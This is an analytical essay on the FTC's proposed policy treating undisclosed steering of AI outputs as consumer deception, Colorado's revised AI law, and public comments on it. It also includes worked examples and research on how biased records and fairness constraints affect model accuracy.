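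To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company said, left out or did something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that it mattered to the consumer's decisions. The FTC's argument about AI starts from advertising slogans. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of them, such as Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers that consumers expect an AI system to pursue the user's goal as well as the technology allows. It also cites a finding that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI output without checking it. It concludes that a company has probably deceived consumers if it secretly steers the output towards a different goal.

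The FTC gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. Or suppose a recruiter pays for a tool that promises to find the people most likely to do a job well, and the developer has quietly added ten points to the score of everyone in one group. The recruiter has not received what the developer advertised, and might have bought another tool had they known. This argument depends on secrecy rather than ideology, so it would apply equally if the extra points went to graduates of the developer's old university.

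The FTC is concerned with deliberate design choices and makes an exception for ordinary technical errors. A company does not break the law when its chatbot invents a court case because of the technology's limits, though it might if it misstated how often this happens. Errors and design choices are hard to separate in chatbots because tuning deliberately changes their answers, and PPC Land points out that the FTC does not define where routine safety tuning ends and ideological steering begins.

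A company can also avoid liability by disclosing clearly that it is, in the FTC's words, "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that the notice must be more prominent the further the output departs from what people expect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* suggests that a company could state prominently and persistently that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of accuracy. Few companies would want to say this, and it would be false if the change had made the system more accurate.

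The FTC's reasoning does not rule out correcting a model for group differences. A recruiter wants to know who can do the job, which may differ from who past managers thought could do it. If those managers underrated one group, a developer who corrects for this is pursuing the recruiter's goal and does not seem to be deceiving anyone. A company that knows its records are skewed but still advertises accurate results could mislead people by leaving the model uncorrected.

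### Colorado's law before and after May 2026

Colorado's first AI Act, passed in 2024, required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", including outputs that could lead to a disparate impact, which is a worse result for one group even if nobody intended it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to strike down the law. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On April 27 a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it.

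The legislature then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, dates to May 14, 2026. The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and focuses on telling people about automated decisions and giving them rights over those decisions. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The FTC acknowledges in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" its law, but thinks the new version "poses many of the same concerns". It worries that an AI company could be liable if a customer uses its product in a discriminatory way, and might change the outputs to protect itself. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes a stronger claim, that a state law "that requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers" conflicts with the FTC Act and therefore gives way to it. Colorado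 does not require companies to keep such changes secret, so a company could disclose them and obey both laws. Arnold & Porter expect states to argue this, but also describe a possible reply, that a state law can give way merely because it obstructs the purpose of a federal one. No court has ruled on the question.

The FTC moved away from disparate impact in August 2026, but it had previously brought cases about unequal treatment. In 2022 it accused Passport, a car dealership group, of charging Black and Latino customers more than similar white customers. In 2023 it took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in its shops without testing how accurate the matches were. The FTC found that this particularly harmed Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. More accurate matching would also have made Rite Aid's treatment of customers more equal, because the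 system harmed the people it wrongly matched.

### What supporters and critics told the FTC

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in the agency's announcement that he wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, was among the proposal's supporters. It called the proposal "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), but wants it to cover foreign propaganda too. The think tank found that state-aligned media are overrepresented in American chatbots' answers about international conflicts. It says models learn from these outlets and quote them because the outlets publish a great deal, charge nothing and share their articles widely.

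Those answers are distorted because the model follows its sources, and an American developer need not have steered them. This supporter's evidence is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that unaltered outputs are truthful. The think tank proposes labelling answers that rely on hostile governments' media, which would tell users about the problem but not correct it.

Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Public Comment re*, agree with the FTC that state AI laws raise free speech problems, but they are wary of letting federal regulators decide what makes a model "accurate". Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, put this more strongly in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, writing that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". To decide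 whether a company had steered a model away from a correct answer, the FTC would need a view of which answer was correct, even if it argued that it was only policing what companies say about their products.

Civil rights groups challenged the factual basis for the FTC's position. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) points out that the FTC cites no consumer whom a company deceived by trying to comply with a state AI law. It also cites surveys in which most people distrust AI, whereas the FTC claims they overwhelmingly trust it. Both sides could be right about the evidence, since people may distrust a chatbot and still not check its answers.

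The committee's main argument is that bias is "itself a source of inaccurate AI outputs". It gives the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in a similar position. It finds it bizarre that fixing this could count as deception. If the applicants are equally good tenants, the fix makes the system more accurate. The committee goes too far when it argues that AI systems cannot reliably predict behaviour, since the model in the bail study did better than judges.

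In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the research and advocacy group EPIC responds to the FTC's question about what consumers expect. It argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state law, and expects not to face discrimination when applying for a flat or a job. It cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that AI systems used for jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. The poll shows what people want, which is not quite the same as what they believe they are getting. EPIC also argues that algorithmic discrimination is itself an unfair practice under Section 5, because it does serious harm that people cannot reasonably avoid, with no benefit large enough to outweigh it.

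The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the FTC falsely claims that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That overstates the FTC's position, which is about steering systems away from users' goals without disclosing it. But the FTC does worry that reducing disparate impact would distort otherwise accurate outputs, and the center replies that more than a decade of research contradicts this. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, attributes the problem to a misunderstanding of how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

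### Accuracy by the records and by the truth

Suppose 100 people apply for a job with the same profile on paper, and 80 of them could do it well. Past managers were prejudiced against people like them, so the records list half of the 80 as unqualified. The records therefore show 40 qualified people and 60 unqualified ones, although only 20 really are unqualified. A model that sees only the profile has to treat all 100 alike:

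| Decision | Agrees with the records | Right about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reject all 100 | 60% | 20% |
| Accept all 100 | 40% | 80% |

A developer who chose the model by its accuracy on the records would pick one that rejects everyone. Switching to a model that accepts everyone would appear to lower accuracy by 20 percentage points, when it would actually raise it by 60.

Biased records do not always lead to the wrong decision. Let q be the share of people who are really qualified, and v the share of those whom the records wrongly list as unqualified. The records then show a qualified share of q(1 − v). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, accepting is the right decision when q is above one half, but the records favour accepting only when

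q(1 − v) > ½

When q is 80%, the records lead to the right decision unless v exceeds 37.5%. If the managers had misjudged only 30% of the qualified people, the records would have shown 56 qualified out of 100, and the model would have accepted everyone. Its estimate of 56% would still have been too low, which would matter if the applicants were competing with others for a few places.

The health-cost software shows the same split in real data. Training it to predict chronic conditions instead of costs makes it less accurate for a hospital that wants to find expensive patients, but more accurate for one that wants to find sick patients.

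A correction still needs independent evidence about the size of the bias, as with the fossil record. Someone who wrongly believed that the records hid half of the qualified people could do as much damage as the managers did. An employer could get evidence of the bias by giving a random sample of the applicants a work trial.

### When a fairness constraint finds the best rule

Developers can sometimes correct for biased labels without knowing how biased they are. Blum and Stangl (2020), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, studied a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group. They proved that, under certain conditions, the model that best fits the biased records while meeting this constraint is also the most accurate possible model for the true data.

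Suppose groups A and B each contain 400 people, 200 with a strong profile and 200 with a weak one. In both groups, 80% of people with a strong profile and 20% of people with a weak one are qualified. The most accurate rule accepts everyone with a strong profile and no one else, and it classifies 80% of people correctly. The records for group A are correct, but the records for group B list half of the qualified people with each profile as unqualified.

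According to the records, only 80 of the 200 people in group B with a strong profile are qualified. A model that can tell the groups apart and simply fits the records will therefore reject everyone in group B. Under equal opportunity it cannot do this while accepting people from group A. It has to reach the same share of each group's qualified people, and the closest fit to the records that does so is to accept the strong profiles in both groups:

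| Method | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Accuracy by the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the records | Strong profiles | Nobody | 77.5% | 65% |
| Fit the records under equal opportunity | Strong profiles | Strong profiles | 72.5% | 80% |

A developer can check the constraint against the faulty records, even without knowing they are faulty, because they miss half of the qualified people with each profile. In group B, the records list 100 qualified people, 80 with a strong profile and 20 with a weak one, so accepting the strong profiles reaches 80% of them. The group actually has 200 qualified people, and the rule reaches 160 of them, which is also 80%.

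Other fairness constraints can fail on the same data. One, similar to ProPublica's demand in the COMPAS dispute, would require the model to accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. According to the records, the best rule accepts 40 of the 200 unqualified people in group A (20%) but 120 of the 300 in group B (40%). The rule looks unfair only because 80 of those 120 are qualified people whom the records wrongly list as unqualified. A developer who insisted on equal rates would have to abandon the best rule.

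Blum and Stangl's result depends on several assumptions:

1. The best rule accepts the same share of each group and is equally reliable in both.
2. The false records affect qualified people in the disadvantaged group at random, whatever their profile.
3. The bias is not too severe for the relative sizes of the groups.
4. The model is flexible enough to represent the best rule.

The assumption of equal shares is close to the "we're all equal" worldview, and the records cannot confirm it. It is also a strong assumption that the errors are random. If the managers had misjudged half of the qualified people with strong profiles but none of those with weak ones, the records for group B would list 80 qualified people with strong profiles and 40 with weak ones. The best rule would then seem to select only 67% of group B's qualified people, compared with 80% of group A's, and the constraint would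 rule it out.

Group size matters because the model is still fitted to the records. Accepting the strong profiles instead of nobody removes 120 recorded errors in group A and adds 40 in group B. If group B were more than three times as large as group A, the added errors would outnumber those removed. Rejecting everyone in both groups would then fit the records better than any other rule that treated the groups equally.

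*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) extends the result to other kinds of data and models. The extended result still assumes that the most accurate rule satisfies the constraint on the true data. A constraint can recover a fair rule that biased records had obscured, but if the most accurate rule is unfair, imposing the constraint doesn't make that rule any less accurate.

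### When the recorded difference is real

Suppose instead that the records are correct for everyone but the groups differ. Group A still has 200 people with a strong profile and 200 with a weak one, while group B has 80 and 320, perhaps because its schools are worse. As before, 80% of people with a strong profile are qualified, compared with 20% of those with a weak one. Accepting only people with strong profiles still gives the correct decision for 80% of each group, and no other rule based on the profiles is more accurate.

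This rule no longer satisfies equal opportunity. It accepts 160 of the 200 qualified people in group A (80%), but only 64 of the 128 in group B (50%), because more of group B's qualified people have weak profiles. To satisfy equal opportunity, a developer has to accept some people with weak profiles from group B, reject some with strong profiles from group A, or do both.

The option that reduces accuracy least is to reject 75 people with strong profiles from group A, of whom 60 are qualified. The rule then accepts half of the qualified people in each group. It makes 45 more mistakes among the 800 people, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 74.4%, and nobody in group B is better off. A developer who wanted to help group B could instead accept 192 of its people with weak profiles, but only about 38 of them would be qualified, and accuracy would fall to 65.6%.

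The FTC's worry is justified in this case. A recruiter who asked for the people most likely to do the job well would get something else, and could fairly complain if nobody had told them. The recruiter might still accept the lower accuracy because the groups had unequal schooling, but that is a decision about what the tool is for.

The developer may also be able to avoid this choice. The constraint reduces accuracy here because the profile is a poor guide to group B's qualified people, half of whom look weak on paper. If a short practical test could identify them, the developer could accept more of them and make fewer mistakes. More information can therefore reduce both the gap and the errors, whereas adjusting the thresholds can only reduce one by increasing the other.

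### How large the costs are in practice

*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used the Broward County data to compare rules that would each detain 30% of defendants. Compared with detaining the riskiest people whatever their race, detaining equal shares of Black and white defendants would increase violent crime by an estimated 9%. Detaining equal shares of the Black and white defendants who would not reoffend would increase it by an estimated 7%. These estimates rely on recorded crime. If arrest records understate violent offending by Black defendants, as they seem to in some places, the true increases could be larger.

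In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that had room for only some of the people who might need them. They found that adjusting the thresholds for different groups after training could make the share of people in need who were reached more equal across groups, with almost no loss of accuracy.

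The loss of accuracy can be small partly because many people near a threshold have almost the same score. Suppose a programme has 100 places, and its model estimates that the last 20 people admitted each have a 52% chance of needing help. If 20 people from another group with a 50% chance replaced them, the programme would admit an average of 0.4 fewer people who need help. If the replacements had only a 20% chance, it would admit 6.4 fewer. The loss depends on how far down the list the developer has to go, which depends on how much the groups' scores differ and how equal the results must be.

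Some models can also be made fairer without losing accuracy. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a statistical test for this in *Testing the Fairness-Improvability of Algorithms*. They applied it to the health-cost software and found that its disparate impact could be reduced without making its predictions less accurate. Equally accurate models can also make different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity. Some of these models may treat groups more equally than others, and a developer can look for those before giving up any accuracy.

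A search for a less discriminatory model can mislead if the developer tries many models on the same records and picks the one that happens to look best. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue that such comparisons have basic problems without fresh data. They also think that a purely numerical definition cannot settle whether a less discriminatory model was available, and that courts would have to ask what search was reasonable.

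Nearly all these studies measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. A correction that lowers measured accuracy by 1% could lower true accuracy by more, or could raise it, as in the example of the prejudiced managers. For a tool like COMPAS, nobody can check the recorded outcomes against actual offending, so the effect of a correction on true accuracy is likely to remain as uncertain as the records.
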